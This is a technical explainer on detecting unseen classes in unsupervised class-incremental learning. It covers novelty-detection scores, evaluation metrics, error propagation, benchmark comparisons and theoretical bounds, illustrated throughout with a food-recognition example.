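# Detecting new classes in continual learning when old and new classes arrive together

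## What is the problem, and which oracle is removed?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that keep learning after their initial training, from data whose composition changes over time. Much of the research concerns image classifiers that learn new categories batch by batch, and most of it assumes what researchers call an oracle, a person or signal that tells the model which incoming images belong to categories it has not learned yet. Without an oracle, a deployed model receives a mix of unlabelled images from familiar and unfamiliar categories, and it has to find the unfamiliar ones before it can learn them.

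*Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a food-recognition system on a phone. Suppose such a model knows fifty dishes, including ramen, and its users upload three thousand photos without captions. Two thousand show dishes the model knows, and the other thousand show dishes it doesn't, such as khachapuri. If the model treats all three thousand as new, it will learn ramen a second time under another name. If it relies on its existing classifier, it will label every khachapuri photo as one of the fifty known dishes, because a standard classifier has no output for "none of these".

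### Learning classes in sequence

van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream, where "incrementally" means that new learning should not overwrite what came before. Neural networks are bad at this. Training moves the network's parameters towards values that suit the current data, nothing holds them near the values that suited earlier data, and accuracy on the earlier material collapses. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 and described it as "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than human forgetting. The name catastrophic forgetting stuck. Lack of capacity is not the cause, since the same network learns both sets of data if old and new samples alternate during training. Replay, perhaps the most widely used remedy, exploits this: the model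 keeps a store of old samples and minimises the sum of its loss on the new data and its loss on the stored data.

Class-incremental learning is the version of continual learning in which the number of categories grows. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network first learns pianos and guitars, then saxophones and violins, and afterwards must choose among all four. Each step, in which a batch of data arrives and the model updates on it, is called a task. In task-incremental learning, which is easier, the network is also told at test time which task a picture comes from, so it only has to choose between two instruments. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) made the availability of that information one of the criteria for sorting benchmarks, which until then had often differed on it without comment.

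Standard continual learning methods train on labels. If no human supplies them, the model can assign its own, called pseudo-labels, and train on those. He and Zhu (2021) did this in *Unsupervised Continual Learning Via Pseudo Labels*. Their model turns each unlabelled image in a task into a vector of numbers, its features, by passing it through every layer except the last. The clustering algorithm k-means splits these vectors into n groups. If the model already knows m classes, the groups become classes m + 1 to m + n, and an existing continual learning method trains on them as if a human had labelled the images.

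Under that numbering, every image in the batch receives a label above m, so none can be labeled as an old class. A ramen photo in the batch therefore becomes a training example for a class other than ramen. He and Zhu explicitly assume in their benchmark protocol that all new data belong to new classes and that the number of new classes per step is fixed and known beforehand.

### Four kinds of help that go by one name

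Papers in this area use "oracle" for at least four different things, and a method that works "without an oracle" may remove only one of them.

One oracle gives the model the task identity of each test sample. Rios and Itti (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Without a Task Oracle*, measured how much this information helps a classifier with task-specific parts. On ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour images in 100 classes, the classifier reached 76.9% accuracy with true task identities and 26.0% with random ones. Their best substitute for the oracle modelled each task's features with a mixture of Gaussians and picked the best match, which gave 59.4% accuracy. This was easier than novelty detection in one respect, because every test image came from a task the model had already learned and the substitute never had to decide that an image belonged to none of them.

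The batch boundary is the moment when new data begin. Many methods rely on it to time maintenance steps such as refreshing the replay store or saving a copy of the model. Research on "task-free" continual learning removes the boundary and lets the mix of categories shift gradually. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that the related term "task agnostic" has no settled meaning. It can refer to missing task identity during testing or training, to unannounced task switches, or to data with no discrete tasks.

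The remaining two are the knowledge of which samples are new and the class labels. Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* that early continual learning research relied on a single oracle for both. But the first can be supplied without the second. A user who marks forty photos as "something you don't know" has told the model which samples are new without naming a dish. A batch that contains only new classes provides the same information implicitly, and the pseudo-label recipe of 2021 still relies on this. A method described as *annotation-free* or *unsupervised* may therefore still depend on being given the new samples separately. *Annotation-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), for instance, removes the labels from the incoming stream, but that alone does not settle whether old classes may appear in a batch with new ones.

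In the central setting, the model isn't told which samples are new, and most or all of the class labels are also missing. Some methods get no labels, while others get a label budget, a small share of each batch that a human may label. As in all class-incremental learning, task identity is also unavailable at test time. Most of these methods still receive their data in announced batches, which gives them a definite moment to look for new classes and a large group of samples to compare with one another, though a deployed model may have neither.

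### From missing task identity to mixed pools

The idea of using novelty detection to drive class-incremental learning is older than the current setting. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed that once a detector finds unfamiliar samples, a classifier could add a new class by averaging the features of its samples, without retraining the network. Their update rule, however, requires that someone has already sorted the samples so that each set contains only one new class.

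He and Zhu's 2022 protocol tests detection before each new task after the first, so a sequence of N tasks gives N − 1 rounds. In each round, the model scores a mixture of held-out test images from the tasks it has learned and from the next task, and has to tell the two apart. The detector may use only the training data of the latest learned task and any old samples the model has stored. He and Zhu also propose a way to correct the scores in this setting. However, the model does not use the detection results afterward; it trains on a batch that contains only new classes. He and Zhu leave batches with both old and new classes to future work.

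Rios, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *incDFM*, took that step in the same year. They refer to the missing help as the "novelty oracle" and let the detector replace it: the samples that it flags as new become the training data. Three later papers, Rios and colleagues' COUQ together with Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, and Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CUAL*, write the setting down in nearly identical form. At task t the model receives an unlabelled pool

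U(t) = U_old(t) ∪ U_new(t)

Here U_new(t) contains samples from D_t, the distribution of the classes that task t introduces, and U_old(t) contains samples from the distributions of earlier tasks, D_k with k < t. The printed formula starts at k = 1, but the classes learned before deployment, at task 0, must also count as old, as they do in COUQ's definition. The model has to separate U_new(t) from U_old(t), tell the new classes from one another, and learn them so that it no longer treats them as new at task t + 1.

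This definition requires that the samples in U_old(t) be unseen and that the old classes not drift. Unseen means that the model never trained on these samples, so it cannot recognise them from memory. The incDFM experiments ensure this by using 80% of a class's training images when the class is new and holding back the rest for later pools. No drift means that images of a known dish in next month's pool follow the same distribution as that dish's training images. CUAL and CONCLAD explicitly exclude drift. This is a real restriction, because a new phone camera or dim restaurant lighting could also make familiar ramen look different from its training images, and a detector that measures distance from those images has no obvious way to tell drift from a new class.

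The definition doesn't fix the mixing ratio (the number of old-class samples per new-class sample) or the number of new classes. CUAL and CONCLAD set the ratio at 2:1. COUQ allows any number of new classes, but the incDFM experiments with a full classification pipeline introduce exactly one per task. This in effect restores the labels, because every flagged sample can be given the next free class number. CONCLAD acknowledges that incDFM is not fully unsupervised for this reason. Largely the same people, most of them at Intel, wrote all four papers, so their agreement on how to pose the problem is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among four independent papers would be.

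A mostly separate literature on clustering arrived at the same pools. Novel category discovery groups unlabelled samples into classes, assuming that all the classes are new. Generalized category discovery also allows old classes in the unlabelled data, as *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025) explains in its survey of this work. Continual generalized category discovery (C-GCD) repeats this task over successive sessions. In the version that *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) adopts, the model trains once on labelled classes, then receives unlabelled sessions that mix old and new classes, and may not keep past data. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) attributes wrong pseudo-labels in this setting to interference from old-class samples and mistakes by the clustering algorithm.

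In *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the model receives samples one at a time and must detect those from new classes itself, but a human then names the class of every sample it flags.

| Work | Which samples are new | Class labels after the first training | Batch boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Zhu, 2021 | given: all of them | none, but the number of new classes is known | given |
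| He and Zhu, 2022 | withheld in the detection test, given in training | none, but the number of new classes is known | given |
| Rios and colleagues, incDFM | withheld | none, but one new class per task | given |
| Rios and colleagues, CUAL | withheld | a small label budget | given |
| *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* | withheld | none | given |
| Kaymak and colleagues | withheld | a human labels each flagged sample | none |

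### How a detector scores novelty

Novelty detection, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, gives each sample a score and compares it with a threshold. Four scores are common baselines, and three of them are computed from the logits f₁(x), …, f_N(x), the classifier's raw outputs for its N known classes. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

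- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the winning class, max_i exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)). A low value suggests novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced it as a baseline.
- ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a temperature T, giving S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T), and evaluates this at a slightly altered image x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)). The alteration raises the score of any image, but it tends to raise the score of familiar images more.
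- Energy is E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T), and here a high value suggests novelty. It comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.
- Mahalanobis distance works on the features z of a sample. Lee and colleagues use the score M(x) = max_k −(z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k), where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k and C is a covariance matrix that all classes share. A low value means that the sample lies far from every known class, with distance measured relative to the usual spread of the features.

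Softmax probabilities are poor direct measures of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They argue that the probabilities are still useful for ranking samples, because familiar samples tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. They showed this for images, text and speech, while most later continual learning work covers only images.

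The energy score addresses a defect in softmax confidence. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the largest logit. Familiar samples tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel and useful information is lost. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, gives a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to an image of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies of the two images, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

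### How to measure a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random new-class sample gets a higher novelty score than a random old-class sample. For example, if three old-class photos have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two new-class photos have scores of 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one new and one old photo. The photo at 0.9 scores higher than all three old ones, and the photo at 0.5 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

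FPR95 is the share of new-class samples that the detector wrongly accepts as old when its threshold is set to accept 95% of old-class samples. Lower is better. The example has only three old photos, so the detector has to accept all three, and the threshold must lie above 0.6. The new photo at 0.5 is then accepted as old and FPR95 is 50%, so the same five scores look much worse by this measure.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of samples assigned to a chosen "positive" group that really belong there, and recall is the share of that group that the detector finds. The chance level of AUPR is roughly the positive group's share of the data, so AUPR values are misleading without it. In He and Zhu's protocol the old classes are the positive group. On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability gets an average AUPR of 0.947 with steps of 5 classes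 and 0.834 with steps of 20, but its AUROC is almost the same (0.679 and 0.681), so it separates old from new classes about equally well in both cases. The AUPR is higher with smaller steps because there are more rounds in which old classes vastly outnumber new ones, which raises the chance level. With equal numbers of test images per class, the average chance level is about 0.86 for steps of 5 and 0.68 for steps of 20.

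AUROC has the opposite weakness because it ignores the ratio of new to old samples, which largely determines how clean the resulting training data are. Suppose a detector for the food app flags 90% of photos of new dishes and 10% of photos of known ones. From the pool of 1,000 new and 2,000 old photos, it collects 900 correct samples and 200 wrong ones. With 20,000 old photos instead, the same detector, with the same AUROC, collects 900 correct samples and 2,000 wrong ones. Most of the photos used to train the model on new dishes would then show known dishes, such as ramen, with the wrong labels.

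## Why are new classes mistaken for old ones, and what does it cost?

The food app will keep labelling khachapuri as one of the dishes it was trained on, however much more it trains on them. Its confidence in these wrong labels is often high, so a detector can't reliably catch them with a simple threshold. Continual learning makes this problem worse in ways that ordinary training does not.

### Where the confidence comes from

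Suppose the classifier knows pizza, ramen and sushi, and a photo of khachapuri, a bread filled with melted cheese, gives logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates them to 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0 and divides each by the total of 58.3, so pizza gets 94%. The three probabilities have to sum to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". The 94% means only that pizza beats ramen and sushi by a wide margin. Logits of 0, −3 and −4 would also give 94%, although the evidence for pizza is then much weaker. (The energy score does tell the two cases apart, at −4.07 and −0.07.)

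Softmax gives the top class a high share only when its logit is well above the others, since three equal logits would give 33% each. Training creates these wide margins by raising the correct class's logit above the rest on images of known dishes. Every training image belongs to one of the classes, so nothing in training discourages a large pizza logit for other kinds of bread with cheese.

The problem gets worse when the old classes had labels and the new ones don't. In *Happy*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on labelled CIFAR-100 classes, then let it train on its own predictions for unlabelled pools of old and new classes. Accuracy on the new classes collapsed, and the network assigned some of their images to old classes. They attribute this to overconfidence in the old classes, which were learned from true labels, and to a regularisation term common in clustering methods.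 The term spreads the average prediction evenly over all classes to stop the model from putting every image into one cluster. With 50 old classes and 10 new ones, an even spread gives the old classes 50/60 of the probability, or 83%, whatever the pool contains. Four such tasks later, there are 90 old classes and their share is 90%.

The resulting errors can affect most new-class images. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* includes results for SimGCD, a method designed for a single round of discovery. In the first session on CIFAR-100, SimGCD correctly classifies 86.4% of old-class test images but only 8.0% of new-class ones. K-means clustering of pre-trained features is much less accurate on the old classes (41.8%) but more accurate on the new ones (32.8%). So pre-trained features can contain a fair amount of information about new classes that the trained classifier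 doesn't use.

Continual updates also introduce a bias among the learned classes. A logit is the dot product of an image's features and a class's weight vector, so a longer vector magnifies the logit. He and Zhu draw on earlier findings that recently learned classes end up with inflated weights, because the last update had plenty of images from those classes and few from earlier ones. (He and Zhu call them "new classes", but by the time the next pool arrives they are the newest of the old classes.)

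Suppose the app learned pizza last, and pizza's weight vector is twice as long as the other two. A ramen photo that would have scored 4 for ramen, 1.5 for pizza and 0 for sushi now scores 3 for pizza, and confidence in ramen drops from 91% to 72%. A khachapuri photo that would have scored 1 for ramen, 1.5 for pizza and 0 for sushi also scores 3 for pizza now, and confidence in pizza rises from 55% to 84%. A detector that looks for low confidence would now flag the ramen before the khachapuri.

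Methods against forgetting have a side effect too. Many of them restrict how far the parameters may move during an update. He and Zhu argue that this lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike and narrows the gap between them, which they write as

D_c = Conf_in − Conf_out

where Conf_in is the confidence on old classes and Conf_out the confidence on new ones. They treat this gap as the quantity that detection depends on, which is only roughly right. AUROC depends on how the samples rank, and the ranking survives if all confidences shrink in proportion. If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.8 and two unfamiliar ones 0.6 and 0.5, a threshold can separate them perfectly. It still can after all four values halve, although the gap has halved as well. A narrower gap does harm only if the scatter within each group doesn't shrink with it, and He and Zhu don't measure the scatter.

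Rios and colleagues add in CONCLAD that the confusion is worst at the start of a task, when the decision boundaries are still immature. These boundaries separate the old classes only from one another. The region for pizza ends where ramen or sushi begins but has no limit in other directions, so khachapuri may fall inside it, even far from the pizza images. A boundary between pizza and khachapuri can form only once the model trains on khachapuri. In the training curves in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, the share of new-class images classified as old falls as training proceeds within each session, which fits this explanation. But that method has components meant to reduce this share, so other methods may not show the same decline.

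### Correcting the outputs

He and Zhu designed a correction for the inflated weights and the lowered confidence. It works on the outputs of a trained model and leaves the training procedure alone. For each learned class i, it divides the logit o_i by the length of that class's weight vector:

ô_i = o_i / ‖W_i‖

In the pizza example, with lengths of 2 for pizza and 1 for the others, this restores the confidences of 91% and 55%.

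Softmax then turns the corrected logits into probabilities ŝ_i. The next step relies on an observation from He and Zhu's earlier work, that continual learners stay good at telling apart the classes they learned in the same task. A familiar image should therefore clearly favour one class within its task, while an unfamiliar image should spread its probability more evenly. The method finds the class with the highest probability, takes the M classes of the task that introduced it, and computes their entropy:

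H = −Σ ŝ_i log_M ŝ_i

The final confidence score is

Conf = max_i ŝ_i / (H + ε)

with ε = 0.00001 to avoid division by zero. (The printed formula for H lacks the minus sign, but the explanation in the text requires it.)

With two classes per task, M = 2. If the model gives a familiar image 0.80 for the winning class and 0.02 for the other class in that task, H is 0.37 and the score is 2.2. If it gives an unfamiliar image 0.60 and 0.30, H is 0.96 and the score is 0.62. Dividing by H therefore increases the familiar image's lead from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.5. The formula doesn't work for tasks with a single class, because there is no logarithm to base 1. It also needs a record of which classes the model learned together, but it doesn't need a task-identity oracle to say which task a test image comes from.

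He and Zhu tested the correction on CIFAR-100 with a network that learned from pseudo-labels and kept 2,000 images for replay. The results are averages over five runs.

| Score | AUROC, steps of 5 classes | FPR95, steps of 5 | AUROC, steps of 20 classes | FPR95, steps of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.681 | 0.877 |
| Energy | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.706 | 0.844 |
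| ODIN | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.839 |
| Division by weight length only | 0.708 | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.854 |
| Division by entropy only | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Both | 0.754 | 0.793 | 0.729 | 0.814 |

With steps of 5 classes, each half of the correction adds about 0.03 to the AUROC of maximum softmax, and together they add 0.075. The advantage over ODIN, the best existing score, is smaller, at 0.031 with steps of 5 and 0.014 with steps of 20. He and Zhu attribute the larger margin with steps of 5 to the greater number of updates (19 instead of 4), which they think worsens both problems. The uncorrected scores don't clearly support this. If the damage built up with every update, maximum softmax should do worse with steps of 5 than with steps of 20, but its AUROC is practically the same. The two settings also differ in how many classes arrive at once, so the comparison can't rule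 out the explanation.

The gain looks less impressive when measured by FPR95. In the food app's pool of 1,000 photos of new dishes and 2,000 of known ones, a detector set to accept 95% of the known dishes wrongly flags 100 of them. The correction lowers FPR95 from 0.855 to 0.793, so the detector finds 207 of the photos of new dishes instead of 145. It still misses almost four in five, and about a third of the photos it flags show known dishes. When He and Zhu applied the correction to another continual learning method, LUCIR, AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.762. Either the correction doesn't fully remove the biases, or much of the overlap between old and new classes has other causes.

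### Losing the task identity

In the incDFM experiments, Rios and colleagues measured how much some detectors depend on a different oracle, the task identity of each sample. The model learned eight datasets in sequence, including flowers, birds, cars, aircraft and house numbers, and at each task it had to flag the images from the next dataset. Its classifier had a separate partition and output head for each dataset. When the true task identity selected the head, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 99.9. Without the task identity, the detector ran each image through all the heads and kept the most confident answer, and AUROC fell to 69.4. The AUROC of an ODIN variant fell from 99.8 to 64.2.

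When a model keeps only the most confident head's answer, any wrongly confident head can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Suppose seven heads are each wrongly confident about 10% of unfamiliar images, and their errors are independent. For about 52% of those images (1 − 0.9⁷), at least one head will be wrongly confident. The same rule also affects familiar images, because a head trained only on birds has had no training on cars.

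The 99.9 isn't a realistic target because, as Rios and colleagues point out, anyone who knows which task an unlabelled image belongs to already knows whether it is new. Mahalanobis distance, computed on features from a frozen backbone (a pre-trained feature extractor whose weights stay fixed), reached 94.7 without any task identities, so the images themselves weren't hard to sort. The drop of 30 points or more therefore comes mostly from weak confidence scores produced by separately trained heads.

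### How errors at one task reach the next

He and Zhu's detector did not affect what their model learned. But when a model trains on the samples its detector flags, wrong decisions at one task can cause more wrong decisions at later tasks, which is called error propagation.

If the detector flags 900 khachapuri photos and 200 ramen photos, and the model learns all 1,100 as class 51, the classifier has ramen under two labels. If some of the mislabelled photos enter the replay store, the model will train on them again at later tasks. Detection can suffer too, because the detector's stored description of class 51 has to cover both dishes. It takes up more of the feature space than khachapuri alone would, so the next new dish is more likely to fall inside it and be mistaken for an old class. Missed khachapuri photos are less of a problem if the model leaves them out of training. If it pseudo-labels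 them as pizza instead, it becomes more confident in the same mistake.

To measure error propagation, Rios and colleagues ran each detector in the incDFM experiments under two conditions. The detector was updated with either the samples it had flagged as new or the true new-class samples. The difference in average AUROC shows how much detection worsens when a detector learns from its own mistakes. Each task brought one new class, with equal numbers of old and new samples, and the CIFAR-100 images were grouped into 20 broader classes. Two of the detectors, DFM and incDFM, use feature reconstruction error (FRE), which is how far a sample's features lie from the subspace fitted to one class. DFM applies it in a single pass and incDFM in repeated rounds.

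| Detector | CIFAR-10, flagged samples | CIFAR-10, true samples | CIFAR-100, flagged samples | CIFAR-100, true samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 66.6 | 73.8 | 45.7 (or 56.4) | 67.2 |
| ODIN variant | 81.6 | 87.3 | 56.0 (or 53.7) | 69.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.2 | 75.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| DFM | 74.0 | 83.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| incDFM | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 96.1 |

The figures in brackets come from the same paper's main comparison of detectors, which also used flagged samples for the updates, so the two sets of figures should match. They match on CIFAR-10 and nearly match for three of the four detectors on CIFAR-100, but the two softmax values there are almost 11 points apart. Depending on which value is used, error propagation on CIFAR-100 lowers the softmax score by 21.5 or 10.8 points and the ODIN variant's score by 13.5 or 15.8. The lower softmax value would be worse than chance, meaning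 that new-class samples tended to look more familiar than old-class ones.

Rios and colleagues conclude that detectors based on a classifier's outputs are particularly vulnerable to compounding errors. The CIFAR-100 results support this under either set of numbers, but the CIFAR-10 results don't, because DFM, which uses no classifier outputs, loses 9.0 points there, more than softmax (7.2) or the ODIN variant (5.7). Mahalanobis distance detects poorly, yet its results barely change on either dataset, so a poor detector's errors don't always compound. Even when softmax is given the true samples, it remains 29 points behind incDFM on CIFAR-100. That is more than half of the original gap, so most of the gap comes from poor detection rather than compounding errors.

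A second measurement comes from COUQ, a method that handles several new classes at once. Rios and colleagues compared its normal version, which learns mostly from pseudo-labeled samples, with one that received the true label of every sample it confidently flagged as new. True labels raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 88.2 to 90.4, and the researchers take this small difference as a sign that COUQ keeps error propagation low. But most of the gain came from the 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes, where true labels raised AUROC from 81.6 to 90.3. They added no more than 1.5 points on any of the other four datasets.

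### Does removing the oracle cause severe degradation?

Rios and colleagues write in CONCLAD that existing methods suffer "severe performance degradation" when incoming pools can contain old classes as well as new ones. They cite their own incDFM paper for this, but that paper compares detectors on mixed pools and doesn't run any method on both mixed and unmixed ones.

CCIC is a semi-supervised method, so it learns from a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones. It is designed for old and new classes that arrive separately, but in the CUAL experiments, Rios and colleagues gave it pools containing both. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, its average accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 92.4% for a learner given the true label of every sample.

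The two learners differ in how many labels they get as well as in how they handle mixing. CCIC had labels for only a small part of each pool (1.25% or 2.5%, since CUAL's description is inconsistent). The CUAL results include a control, a learner that labels a few random samples, trains on those with replay, and doesn't use the rest of the pool.

| Dataset | All labels | A few random labels, rest ignored | CCIC |
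|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K subset | 92.4 | 71.9 | 58.0 |
| Places (scene photos) | 63.3 | 35.6 | 26.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.0 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 76.5 | 48.2 | 34.8 |

The shortage of labels alone accounts for 20.5 points of the 34.4-point gap on the ImageNet-21K subset, and for an even larger share of the gap on the other three datasets. CCIC scores another 5 to 14 points lower than training without the unlabelled data, so its way of using that data does seem to make results worse. Confusion among several new classes is probably not the main reason, because CCIC still reaches only 63.1% on the ImageNet-21K subset when each task adds a single new class. But without a run of CCIC on unmixed pools, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from mixing and how much from CCIC being poorly suited to these datasets.

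Another comparison in CUAL keeps the basic learner and the label budget the same and changes only the use of pseudo-labels. A replay learner that uses entropy to choose which samples to label reaches 76.1% accuracy on the ImageNet-21K subset. When it also trains on its own most confident predictions, accuracy drops to 61.7%, as one would expect if many of those predictions are wrong. The size of the harm varies considerably. In a similar test for COUQ, with samples chosen at random for labeling, Rios and colleagues found that pseudo-labels based on standard confidence scores lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average over five datasets, though they improved it on plant photos.

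The incDFM experiments provide a cleaner test of what happens without an oracle that identifies the new samples. Rios and colleagues trained the same classifier, with the same replay strategy, on new-class samples from mixed pools, and changed only how they selected those samples. Each task added one new class, so identifying the new samples also determined their labels. With the true new samples, final accuracy on the four datasets ranged from 77.2% to 94.0%. Accuracy was 23 to 51 points lower when they selected samples by softmax confidence, but only 2 to 11 points lower when they used incDFM. On the same data, the accuracy lost by removing the oracle therefore depends heavily on the detector that replaces it.

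Rios and colleagues also varied the mixing ratio on CIFAR-10. As the number of old-class samples per new-class sample rose from one to four, softmax's AUPR for new classes fell from 63.5 to 34.6. Much of this decline comes from the chance level, which fell from 50 to 20 over the same range, so the drop is not strong evidence by itself that mixing hurts, although mixing does contaminate the training data.

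Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Grow and Merge*, come closest to isolating the effect of mixing old and new classes. They ran unsupervised methods on CIFAR-100 with pools that contained only new classes and with pools that contained both. They also combined each of two methods for discovering new classes, AutoNovel and DRNCD, with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps the updated model's outputs close to the previous model's. Their own method, GM, first filters out samples that lie close to the average features of a known class, then looks for new classes among the rest. In the table, forgetting is the largest drop in accuracy on known classes since the first training.

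| Method | New-class accuracy, unmixed | New-class accuracy, mixed | Forgetting, unmixed | Forgetting, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNovel | 29.7 | 5.7 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| AutoNovel with LwF | 27.8 | 5.6 | 23.9 | 61.9 |
| DRNCD | 8.5 | 5.1 | 65.0 | 43.8 |
| DRNCD with LwF | 3.6 | 4.1 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| GM | 36.0 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| GM without the filter | not tested | 10.6 | not tested | 4.7 |

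AutoNovel loses about four-fifths of its new-class accuracy when the pools are mixed. DRNCD's accuracy is so low on unmixed pools that it had little room to fall. GM loses 5.4 points, or 6.3 points (from 34.4% to 28.1%) when it also has to estimate the number of new classes. These comparisons hold the method and dataset constant, but if the mixed pools contained fewer new-class images than the unmixed ones, part of the drop would come from that. Comparing GM with and without its filter avoids this problem because both versions face the mixed setting, and the filter adds 20 points. The claim of severe degradation therefore holds for AutoNovel, which treats the whole pool as new, but not for GM, which sorts the pool first.

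However, GM forgets less without its filter than with it. One possible reason is that old-class images in the unfiltered pool enter training and act somewhat like replay, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

Mixed pools of unlabelled images went along with better results in the competition that Moraiti and Karypidis (2025) describe in *Technical Report for the 5th CLVision Challenge at CVPR*. A model went through 50 rounds of training, each with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled images. In the first scenario, the unlabelled images came from the same classes as the round's labelled ones. In the second, they could also come from classes in earlier or later rounds, and the third scenario added 30 irrelevant classes. The organisers' baseline scored 7.96% in the first scenario, 10.66% in the second and 9.54% in the third. Moraiti and Karypidis's final entry, which placed fourth, scored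 17.49%, 22.44% and 23.64%.

They attribute the better results to the images of old classes in the unlabelled pool. Their method penalises changes in the model's outputs and features, which protects old classes better when the penalty is applied to images of those classes. The method also assigns pseudo-labels, but only to images whose features are similar enough to the average of a learned class. In one important respect, the competition was easier than the oracle-free setting, because the labelled images introduced every new class. The model could therefore benefit from old-class images in the pool without having to discover any new classes there.

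## When is it possible in principle to tell new classes from old?

Even the best detector can't separate two dishes that look the same in every photo. How much error is unavoidable depends largely on the data the learner has. A learner that has only photos of known dishes must rely on assumptions about what a new dish will look like. If it also has an unlabelled pool, it can search for kinds of photos that are more common in the pool than among its stored photos.

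### Splitting a prediction into task and class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, assume that every image belongs to exactly one class and every class to exactly one task. The probability that image x belongs to class j of task k is then a product:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) · P(task k | x)

If an oracle supplies the task identity, a model only has to estimate the within-task probability P(class j | task k, x). Without the oracle, it also has to estimate the task probability P(task k | x). This idea goes back to *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022).

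Kim and colleagues measure errors by cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the losses add exactly:

H_class = H_within + H_task

If the app gives a ramen photo a probability of 0.8 for the correct task and 0.9 for ramen within that task, ramen gets 0.72 overall. The loss is 0.33, of which 0.22 comes from predicting the task and 0.11 from predicting ramen within it.

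To connect task prediction with novelty detection, they give each task k its own detector, which outputs a probability P′_k that an image belongs to that task. They prove that good task prediction and good detection imply each other:

- If a model predicts tasks with loss H_task, its task probabilities can serve as the detectors' outputs, and no detector's loss exceeds H_task.
- If each detector k has a loss of at most δ_k, dividing each output by the sum of all outputs gives a task predictor with H_task ≤ e^(δ_c) · Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)), where c is the correct task. This bound goes to zero as the detectors' losses do.

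However, the detectors' errors add up as the number of tasks grows, so detectors that are accurate enough for three tasks may not be for thirty. Suppose there are ten tasks and each detector gives the right answer a probability of 90%. For a ramen photo, the correct task's detector outputs 0.9 and the other nine output 0.1 each. These outputs sum to 1.8, so normalizing them gives the correct task a probability of only 50%.

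Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good detection are "necessary and sufficient" for good class-incremental learning. They are sufficient in that if both have low enough losses, the class loss is low too. They are necessary in that any model with a class loss of η also yields a within-task predictor, a task predictor and detectors with losses of at most η. This follows because losses can't be negative, so neither H_within nor H_task can exceed their sum. A good model doesn't need a separate detector module, since adding up its class probabilities within each task gives the detectors' outputs. Both results concern a trained model and don't cover how to train one or whether the available data are enough to do so.

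The result for ordinary class-incremental learning only requires each detector to reject classes from the other learned tasks, which Kim and colleagues call closed-world detection. The detector for the ramen task must reject sushi if the app learned sushi in another task, but it never has to reject khachapuri, which the app hasn't learned. A perfect class-incremental learner could therefore be unable to detect new classes.

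They extend the theory to new classes by adding an extra task for "none of these". Its probability is proportional to Π_k (1 − P′_k), the product of the detectors' rejection probabilities. If ten detectors each reject a khachapuri photo with 90% probability, this product is 0.35, and their ten outputs of 0.1 sum to 1. After normalization, "none of these" gets 0.35/1.35, or 26%, and each learned task gets 7%. The right answer is still the most probable, but its probability is much lower than the 90% from each detector.

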